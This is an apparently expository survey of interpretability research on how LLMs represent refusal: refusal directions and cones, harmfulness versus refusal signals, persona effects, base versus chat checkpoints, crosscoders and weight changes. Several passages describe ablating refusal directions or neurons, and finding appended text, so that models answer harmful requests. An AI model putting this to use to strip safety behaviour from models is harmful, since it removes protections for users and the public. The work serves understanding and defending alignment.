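In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by training instead of by subtracting means. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until it passed both tests, with a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless requests. On average, the resulting directions controlled refusal at least as well as the difference of means, and removing them did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Part of the TruthfulQA loss therefore seems to come from other information mixed into the difference of means, rather than from the loss of refusal.

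The team then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. They trained a set of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N and considered every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

Such a region is a cone. With b₁ = (1,0) and b₂ = (0,1), it contains every arrow that points up, right or anywhere in between. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight could turn an arrow away from refusal. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone, removed them one at a time and measured how often the model gave harmful answers. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As they added dimensions, the worst directions in a cone became less effective, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models. A larger model may have more room for such directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 numbers in Qwen 2.5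 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

A five-dimensional cone does not imply five mechanisms. When two directions are perpendicular, removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer. But the next layer computes its output from the altered vector, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Removing either direction could therefore interrupt the same process at a different point.

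They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.) The team found several directions that were independent of the difference of means and of each other. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but still much more effective than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together produced more harmful answers than removing one, and removing four or more produced more than removing the difference of means. Combining difference-of-means vectors from several layers did not produce this gain. These results are better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

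Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference of means, so their search may have missed mechanisms that work differently. Gradient descent can also find directions that affect the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on them but that the model doesn't normally use. To check this, they searched for text that would suppress one of the independent directions when appended to a harmful request. With the text they found, the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed the direction itself. Input text can therefore suppress the direction, but the search for that text also rewarded harmful answers directly, so suppressing the direction may not have caused them.

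### Recognising harm without refusing

In the original experiment, the model refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the difference of means could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

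Zhao and colleagues read the activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. They chose these because chat models refuse much less often when the template tokens between the two are missing, which suggests that those tokens play a part in the decision to refuse. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, and a harmful request that the model went on to answer was still close to the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, and the same request was close to the harmless ones.

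Zhao and colleagues took a "harmfulness direction" from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. They therefore used a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

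This shows that the two directions do different things, but it is weaker evidence that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm intact. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction works at a shallow level, making the model produce words with a negative or declining sense. But if the direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the question, the answer "No" is little evidence of how the model assesses the cake. When the team added the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb, the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No", as a push towards negative words would predict. The harmfulness direction's effect is harder to explain this way, because it changed a "No" to a "Certainly".

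Zhao and colleagues also used the distinction to detect prompts that persuade a model to answer a harmful request. Some of these prompts suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of such prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

If the harmful requests in a data set tend to end in a bare word and the harmless ones in a full stop, a harmfulness direction computed as the difference of means at the last token will partly encode punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) ran into this problem with models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the token that ended the instruction explained how strongly the harmfulness direction appeared, so the study stopped using that direction for comparison. A low cosine between harmfulness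 and refusal could therefore come partly from how the requests end. This doesn't overturn the cake experiment, in which the direction changed the model's answer in a meaningful way.

### Kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a question is incomplete, requires abilities the model lacks, or treats the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 categories of requests. Six concerned safety, content policy or professional advice, four concerned missing information or abilities, and one consisted of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They computed a difference of means for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early Qwen 7B chat model.

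In Gemma, the cosines between these 11 directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6 (0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees), and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same category typically had cosines of 0.95 or more, so sampling chance cannot explain the differences between categories. The safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. That fits with a further finding by Zhao and colleagues, who compared only categories of harm and found the refusal direction fairly consistent across them.

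Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations, on a test set of which the unmodified models refused exactly half. Nearly every direction pushed refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts above 85%, and often to 100%. The researchers concluded that the directions work like a single control knob. But at the reported strengths, most directions made the models refuse almost everything, which would hide any differences between them. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen, where it left refusal at about the original 50%.

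The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. In Gemma, the direction from prompts that treat the model as human produced refusals that always cited the model's limitations, such as not being a person. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced confused replies that asked for more context. In Llama, the wording matched the direction less closely, and the "human" direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

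Removing directions gave more varied results than adding them. Removing a safety direction made refusal collapse on the safety categories, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in the four categories about missing information or abilities. A second test used harmful prompts that the unmodified models had refused. Removing most single-category directions undid few of these refusals, and the best single-category direction in Gemma undid 14.1%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. The general safety direction undid only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in the first test, though the mix of prompts may be part of the reason. The mixed direction's success may also help explain why the original experiment worked so well, since Arditi and colleagues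 had drawn their harmful requests from several collections.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A small core of features was active across all kinds of refusal. Many others were specific to one or two kinds, such as features for legal disclaimers or "I don't understand" replies.

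Prompts about crime and prompts with missing words differ in topic and form as well as in the reason for refusal, which could make their refusal directions less similar. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in each set asked for something the model could not know, such as the phone number of an invented person. Another asked for something it should not give, such as private details of a real person. The other two were answerable versions of these. In all six models, the cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is higher than most of the values from Joad and colleagues, partly because the prompts were matched and perhaps also because Son and colleagues chose the layer with the highest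 similarity.

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify". The direction shared by safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge raised the probability of words such as "sorry" and lowered that of "sure". The difference between the two kinds became pronounced only in the final layers, where it separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge. But a classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

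Mistaken refusals of harmless requests fit a single direction least well. Joad and colleagues computed a direction by comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, and its cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction was only about 0.1. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it takes more dimensions to explain 80% of the variation in activations for mistaken refusals than for correct ones. That could be because the model refuses harmless requests for many reasons, or just because the requests are more varied.

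### Refusal and persona

A chat model's refusals also depend on the character it is playing. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a "compliant persona" direction by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be compliant and when it was instructed to be the opposite. They added this direction at one of the later layers and measured refusal on 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction or by removing the persona direction.

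| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: refused | Qwen2.5 7B: refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added earlier | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added later | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
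| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The cosine between the persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction is not simply the refusal direction reversed. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal but that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The recovery to 96.8% was close to guaranteed, because removing a vector at the layer where the researchers have just added it mostly undoes their own intervention. The recovery to 85.9% two layers later is more informative, because other layers had by then processed the altered activations, yet the model could still refuse once the persona component was removed. The researchers also chose the layer at which they added the persona, so the better results from a later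 intervention than an earlier one may reflect that choice as much as where a persona acts in normal use.

After the persona was added, 56.2% of Llama's replies were degenerate, meaning incoherent or broken, and 42.2% complied. The persona therefore did not simply make the models helpful to criminals. The labels seem noisy, because the same procedure classified 25.9% of the unmodified Qwen model's replies as degenerate.

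*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied role-play requests, mainly in language models that do not use the transformer architecture. In one test, strengthening the refusal direction left an attack success rate of 38.0%, suppressing the persona direction introduced by the role-play left 79.5%, and doing both left 17.5%. The two directions pointed partly opposite ways (cosine −0.30), but in the transformers studied, they pointed partly the same way.

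The refusal direction might also merely mark that an assistant is speaking. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction for a chat model's default persona and reports that steering away from it made three models more likely to take on other identities. Zhong and Li extracted this axis in their two models and found that its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. This makes sense because the refusal direction compares two groups of requests within one chat checkpoint. The model acts as the assistant in both groups, so most of what marks the assistant cancels out in the subtraction.

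### One control, several parts

Arditi and colleagues showed that changing one direction is enough to control refusal. The later studies found that refusal involves several directions and features. These findings are compatible, because one component can switch a behaviour on and off without being the only one involved.

Suppose a model adds up evidence along three independent directions and refuses when the total exceeds 5.5. A harmful request scores 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 7. Removing the first direction leaves 4, and removing either of the others leaves 5, so the model complies. A harmless request scores 1 in total, and adding 5 along any one direction raises it to 6, so the model refuses. Each direction therefore passes both of the original tests, even though none carries the whole signal. If the harmful request had scored 4 along each direction, removing one would have left 8, and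 the model would still have refused. Whether removing one direction stops the refusal therefore depends on how far the total exceeds the threshold, as well as on how many directions contribute to it. Training could in principle widen that margin by spreading refusal over more directions.

Overlap between directions explains why adding them looks so uniform and removing them does not. Take two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, typical of those that Joad and colleagues found. Adding a vector of length 10 along the first also moves the activation by 5 along the second. With enough strength, either one will push the model into refusing. But removing the first direction takes away only the part of the second that they share. What remains of the second has length

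√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

so 87% of it survives. A model that refuses incomplete requests mainly along the second direction could go on refusing them, much as the models did when Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction.

### Why the chat checkpoint alone is not enough

All of these experiments intervene only on chat checkpoints, so they don't show where refusal came from. Safety training might have created the refusal direction from nothing. The base checkpoint might already have represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones, with safety training only connecting that difference to words of refusal. Or the base might have had both the direction and the connection, and training strengthened them. In all three cases, removing the direction from the chat checkpoint would stop it refusing, and adding the direction would make it refuse.

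Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, and they note that it remains open whether safety training teaches a model about harm or mainly teaches it when to refuse. Joad and colleagues also make no claim about base models.

Son and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after comparison. They gave three chat models further training in both kinds of refusal and measured the directions again. The cosine between the two directions fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma. Most of the shared direction was therefore already present before the extra training. But the models could already refuse by then, so the experiment can't show whether the direction came from their original safety training or from pretraining.

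## Whether refusal is already present in the base checkpoint

Base checkpoints refuse some harmful requests, sometimes in the same words as a chat checkpoint, so refusal doesn't always first appear in post-training. Researchers disagree about how much of the chat checkpoint's refusal mechanism is already in the base. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, a refusal direction taken from the chat checkpoint also controls refusal in the base checkpoint, but in Olmo 3 the two checkpoints' own refusal directions are almost perpendicular.

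### How often base checkpoints refuse

In September 2024, a group of interpretability researchers that included one of Arditi's co-authors gave the 100 JailbreakBench requests to three base checkpoints (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions, using an early Vicuna as the chat version of LLaMA 1. On average, the base checkpoints refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat checkpoints 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base checkpoints were not refusing at random. The researchers scored refusals by matching phrases at the start of each reply.

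The researchers also had to choose a prompt format for each base model, since none had been trained to answer requests. The official chat template worked for the Qwen base. The Gemma base mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so they changed the template's label for the reply from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they used Vicuna's plain "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:" labels. They left out Vicuna's system prompt because it describes a helpful and polite assistant, which might have led the base model to act like one.

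These choices matter because a base checkpoint only predicts how a document continues. After a harmful request, the label "assistant" suggests a character who may well decline. A reader of the results pointed out that the same model would probably predict fewer refusals if the label were "henchman".

Other measurements give very different rates. AdvBench, in the table, is another list of harmful instructions.

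| Base checkpoint | Requests | Base refused | Chat refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B (average) | JailbreakBench | 48% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 21% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 55% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 61% | – |

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the Llama 3.1 figures, and *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports those in the last two rows. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related, so much of the gap between 21% and 55% probably comes from differences in the requests, prompts and scoring. Yu and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 35% for the Qwen base on another set of requests, BeaverTails. They also ran Llama Guard 3 on the Llama base's HarmBench replies, and it labelled 48% of them unsafe. That share and the 55% counted as refusals add up to almost 104%, so at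 least about 4% of the replies counted as both. The exact rates therefore mean little, but these base checkpoints clearly refuse a substantial share of harmful requests.

### Did they learn it from chatbots?

Some readers objected that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 are not base models in the traditional sense, because Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data and Alibaba may have added instruction data to Qwen 1.5's, as it did to Qwen2's. Both models also postdate ChatGPT.

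LLaMA 1 is harder to explain this way, because its web data predates ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. One of the researchers also tested Pythia 12B, which EleutherAI trained on an older public dataset, and it refused 13% of them. With Vicuna's system prompt added, Pythia refused every harmful request. This result is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get the same score.

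The older models also refuse differently. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. When the researchers strengthened refusal in LLaMA 1 using the model's own refusal direction, it often said that it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to help. They called these "incompetent refusals", and Pythia produced many of them too. People online often write that they can't help with something, usually because they don't know how. A base model could learn from such text what a refusal sounds like without learning that harm is a reason to refuse.

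Chatbot text isn't necessary for refusal, but pretraining data can still affect how safe a base checkpoint is. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested this on base models trained for the purpose, before any fine-tuning. Adding reflections on safety to the pretraining data lowered the attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant of the method lowered it to 1.0%.

### Moving a direction between checkpoints

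Even if a base checkpoint refuses, post-training might replace the mechanism behind its refusals. To test this, the 2024 group used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to extract a refusal direction from each base and chat checkpoint, then applied both directions to the base checkpoint.

Adding either direction made the base checkpoints refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and it made them refuse harmless ones too. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing either direction from the base nearly eliminated its refusals. The group concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

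LLaMA 1 fit this account less well. Removing either its own refusal direction or Vicuna's hardly changed how often it refused. In Vicuna, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusal, but removing the LLaMA 1 direction did not. Post-training may have created a different mechanism in Vicuna. Another possible explanation is that LLaMA 1 was a weaker model, since it sometimes just repeated the instruction.

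Du and colleagues ran the reverse test, applying the base model's refusal direction to post-trained models. They used Meta's Instruct model and an SFT model trained on the Tülu 3 data, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each model refused after the researchers removed a direction on harmful requests or added it on harmless ones.

| Direction used | SFT, removed | SFT, added | Instruct, removed | Instruct, added |
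| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| From the base | 99% | 85% | 95% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | 79% | 100% | 36% | 98% |
| From Instruct | – | – | 1% | 100% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on Instruct. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and they report the same for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, two of the pairs from the 2024 experiments. But adding the base model's direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the direction still affected at least one post-trained model. In the base model, as in LLaMA 1, the direction was enough to cause refusal but mostly not needed for it. Adding it raised refusal of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, while removing it lowered refusal of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%.

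Du and colleagues also extracted a truthfulness direction by comparing true statements with false ones, and it was very similar in the base, SFT and Instruct models. The base model's direction changed Instruct's true-or-false answers about as well as Instruct's own direction did. The large change in the refusal direction is therefore not a side effect of a general shift in the residual stream.

Yu and colleagues looked for the base's refusal mechanism among individual neurons in the MLP layers. They kept the weights fixed and trained an on-off switch for each neuron, so that the selected neurons would produce refusals by themselves and the rest would produce harmful answers. The selected neurons made up less than 1% of the neurons. Switching them off in the Llama 3 8B base reduced refusals on HarmBench from 55% to zero and raised the attack success rate from 48% to 91%. Switching off a random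 set of the same size reduced refusals only to 38% and left the attack success rate nearly unchanged at 49%.

This is good evidence that refusal in the Llama base depends on identifiable parts of the network. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5, because switching off random neurons cut refusals from 61% to 23%. There is also no unique set of refusal neurons, since repeated searches at the same Llama checkpoint found sets that overlapped by only 26%.

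### Tracking refusal through Olmo 3's training

Olmo 3's developers released its intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can track how a representation forms. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for moral content and for refusal in the 7B model.

Reblitz-Richardson compared activations on morally loaded and neutral text from three datasets. Each dataset gave one direction, and the paper calls the span of the three a moral subspace. The subspace's cosine with its final pretraining state was already 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering its cosine with the base version to 0.757. DPO and RL barely moved it further.

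The refusal direction has no such continuity. Reblitz-Richardson extracted a refusal direction from the base checkpoint by comparing harmful with harmless requests. Its cosine with the Instruct model's refusal direction was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

A cosine of 0.155 is still more than chance would produce. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)). Olmo 3 7B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives

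√(2 / (3.14 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012

This baseline is too low, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so unrelated directions taken from them tend to overlap. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations. About 95% of these gave a cosine below 0.070. The measured value is roughly twice that, so the base checkpoint has a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

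When Reblitz-Richardson split the prompts in half and extracted each direction twice, the two versions of each agreed almost perfectly, so noise in the estimates doesn't explain the low value. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor's cosine with its own final state rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its cosine with the chat checkpoint's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. The precursor therefore wasn't gradually turning into the chat checkpoint's direction either.

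The paper exaggerates the difference by contrasting 0.155 with 0.999. The 0.155 compares the base with the chat checkpoint, while the 0.999 describes stability within pretraining. The base-to-chat figure for moral content is 0.757, which is still far higher than 0.155, but the two were measured at different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the moral activations over the words of each text and took the refusal activations at a template token just before the reply. Olmo's developers had dropped the template markers from midtraining, so the base had probably had little chance to learn what that token was for. Some of the gap may reflect this rather than anything about refusal.

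Harm may be a better comparison for refusal than moral content in general. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 matched pairs of requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about handling them honestly, and copied parts of the activations from one request to the other. Copying 16 moral directions carried over 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction carried over 33% of the effect on refusal. If refusal in Olmo depends more on harm than on morality in general, a fairer test of continuity would follow the harm direction from the base checkpoint to the chat checkpoint.

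### Why a direction can transfer when the cosine is low

The cosine compares how harmful requests shift the activations in each checkpoint, while a transfer test measures how the later layers respond when a researcher imposes a shift. Post-training could greatly change the shift that harmful requests produce while barely changing how the later layers respond to an imposed one.

Suppose the base's later layers already turn a large shift along some direction c into "I cannot", but harmful requests rarely cause such a shift. Suppose also that harmful and harmless requests differ in the base mostly by subject matter, which lies along other directions. The base's own difference of means would then have a low cosine with c. If post-training makes harmful requests shift the activations strongly along c, the chat checkpoint's direction would be close to c. Adding that direction to the base would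 produce refusals because the later layers already respond to it, and removing it would prevent the few refusals that the base produces. This would fit both the Gemma and Qwen transfer results and a low cosine like Olmo's.

As with overlapping directions inside one chat checkpoint, adding the base's direction to a chat checkpoint may trigger a refusal even if removing it has little effect. At a cosine of 0.155, removing it leaves 99% of the chat checkpoint's own direction, so refusal should be almost unaffected. But adding a vector of length 20 along the base's direction shifts the activations by 3.1 along the chat checkpoint's, which may be enough. The 2024 group could adjust the strength of the added vector, so their successes with addition are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than their successes with removal. Wollschläger and colleagues also found perpendicular directions that each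 control refusal within a single chat checkpoint, so two directions can have the same effect without being similar.

The base checkpoint's "refusal direction" may be mostly a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions inside one Llama 2 chat model, close to the value Reblitz-Richardson found between two Olmo checkpoints. If the base direction represents what the request is about and the chat direction represents the decision to refuse, we should expect a low cosine between them, and it would not show that post-training discarded an earlier refusal mechanism.

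### Looking for features that only the chat checkpoint has

All of these comparisons start from a direction that researchers chose in advance. Model diffing aims to find whatever training changed, including things nobody thought to look for. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that rewrites the activations of two checkpoints using one shared dictionary of features. For a given token, feature j has a single strength fⱼ but a separate vector for each checkpoint. Leaving out a constant term,

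base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ × (base vector of feature j)

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ × (chat vector of feature j)

Researchers call a feature chat-only if its base vector has length zero, meaning it contributes nothing to the base model's activations. In principle, these are the features that post-training added.

A crosscoder's list of chat-only features can be mostly wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only were also present in the base model.

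The errors come from the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. In the standard crosscoder, the penalty for each feature is its strength times the combined length of its two vectors. If a feature matters only a little in the base, setting its base vector to zero can reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error, so the feature looks absent. The penalty can also be the same for one shared feature as for separate chat-only and base-only copies. At strength 1, a shared feature with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and the two separate copies have a penalty of 1 each, which is also 2. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

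To detect these errors, the researchers calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only feature best fit the base checkpoint's activations, and divided that by the amount that best fit the chat checkpoint's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat checkpoint, and a ratio near one means both checkpoints have it. They then trained a different crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and has no penalty on vector length. Two copies of a feature take up two of those places instead of one, which discourages splitting it. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check.

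Several of the survivors concerned refusal. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responded strongly to a user's remark about disliking French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Others responded to false claims by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings.

These features also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added them to the base's activations, ran the result through the chat checkpoint's remaining layers, and measured how close the output came to the real chat checkpoint's. Near the start of the reply, adding the more chat-specific half of the top features closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence, while adding the other half closed 6%. Although most of the conversations were ordinary, the gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured as over whole replies. So the early peak in divergence that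 Qi and colleagues found on harmful answers is probably not specific to safety training.

Correcting the penalty doesn't make the list complete. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), standard crosscoders tend to favour shared features because each feature has to help rebuild both models' activations. In a synthetic test, reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, though usually with more false positives.

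Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active in different situations. It gives each feature a single activation strength, shared by both checkpoints. If post-training makes an existing feature respond to harmful requests, the crosscoder may have to represent the new use as a separate, chat-only feature.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, looked for this kind of reuse. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the Gemma 2 2B base alone. They chose the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat checkpoint and combined them to approximate that checkpoint's refusal direction. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real direction. An approximation built from the 64 features that rose most in the base reached only 0.34, and the two sets shared only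 five features.

Removing the first approximation from the chat checkpoint lowered the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real direction did. Removing the second lowered it only to about 70%. This suggests that post-training built much of the refusal direction out of existing features by making them active on harmful requests. But a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, so post-training could also have added new features. The chat activations also came from a template token and the base activations from a line break, which may account for some of the difference between the two groups.

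### Recognising harm and acting on it

Pretraining may teach a model to recognise harmful requests, and post-training may then connect that recognition to refusal, which would reconcile these findings. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that units tied to refusal in Qwen3 chat models already largely separate harmful from harmless requests in the base checkpoints, which provides some support for the claim about pretraining.

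Some base checkpoints already refuse, so the claim that post-training builds the connection between the refusal direction and refusal behavior needs qualifying. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the chat checkpoint's direction stops the base checkpoint's refusals, so some of the connection must exist before post-training. In these models, post-training is better described as strengthening the connection than building it. "Building" may be more accurate for LLaMA 1 and Llama 3.1, where removing the base checkpoint's own direction barely affects its refusals.

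Yu and colleagues tested whether safety training can work by strengthening an existing mechanism. They trained the Llama 3 8B base on refusals but allowed changes only to the neurons they had already linked to refusal. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 50% to 6%, compared with 17% when training could change the whole network and 19% when it could change only a random set of neurons. The restricted model also refused only 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 18.8% for the model trained without restrictions. But when they trained the Qwen2.5 base with DPO, the attack success rate fell to zero in all three conditions, including the one with random neurons. Training can evidently produce refusal by changing many different sets of neurons, so its success with the refusal-linked neurons doesn't show that ordinary post-training uses them.

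Differences in pretraining data probably explain some of the variation between models. Galichin and colleagues found that feature dictionaries from Qwen2.5 base models worked almost as well on the chat versions, while those for Gemma and Llama lost more. They attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. A base model pretrained on many chatbot conversations needs to change less during chat training. The content that influences refusal may also differ between model families. In the copying experiment, moral content influenced refusal about as much as it influenced moral judgement in Llama 3.1, but not in Olmo.

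Olmo 3 doesn't fit the data explanation neatly. Its base was very probably trained on examples of refusal during midtraining, yet its refusal direction hardly resembles the chat checkpoint's. Olmo 3 is also an odd model to generalise from about refusal, because the Instruct version refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests. Adding Olmo's chat direction to its base, and removing it, would show whether Olmo really differs from Gemma and Qwen or whether the cosine similarity just fails to detect a connection that is already there.

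## Comparing weights: how large and how localised is the change?

Post-training can affect a model only by changing its weights, so the difference between the base and chat weights contains everything post-training did. It is harder to find out which part of that difference matters for safety. Several studies find that safety training can change behaviour with very little change to the weights, but they disagree about whether the change that matters is in a small, identifiable part of the network.

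### What a weight difference can do

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. For any one matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W(chat) − W(base)

and the chat checkpoint's output is the base's output plus ΔWx. Suppose the base matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and the difference has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0).

| Input | Base output | Added by ΔW | Chat output |
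| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The difference ΔW changes the output for the first input but not for the perpendicular one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. ΔW has rank 1 because it can only add multiples of (0, 1).

A small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, the usual measure of a matrix's size, ΔW is 0.5 and W is about 2.24. The base matrix always gives zero as its second output number, so if a later layer triggers a refusal whenever that number exceeds 0.3, this rank-1 change determines whether the model refuses. A low-rank change can also alter every weight. For example, a matrix filled with a single repeated nonzero number has rank 1.

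### Directions the original weights do not use

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied a model of about three million parameters trained on an artificial language. Each request combined symbols for an operation, which acted like a verb such as "design", with symbols for its object, such as "cycle" or "bomb". Only the combination made a request unsafe. The researchers first taught the model to carry out the operations, then trained it to answer unsafe requests with a single "null" symbol, their stand-in for refusal. For this second step, they compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and unlearning, which rewards the safe answer and penalises the unsafe one.

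They had the checkpoint from just before safety training, so their ΔW contained only the change from that training. This isn't possible with any released base and chat pair. They examined the first MLP matrix in the last two layers. ΔW had a clear effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones. Its outputs lay mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce, like the second output number in the example above.

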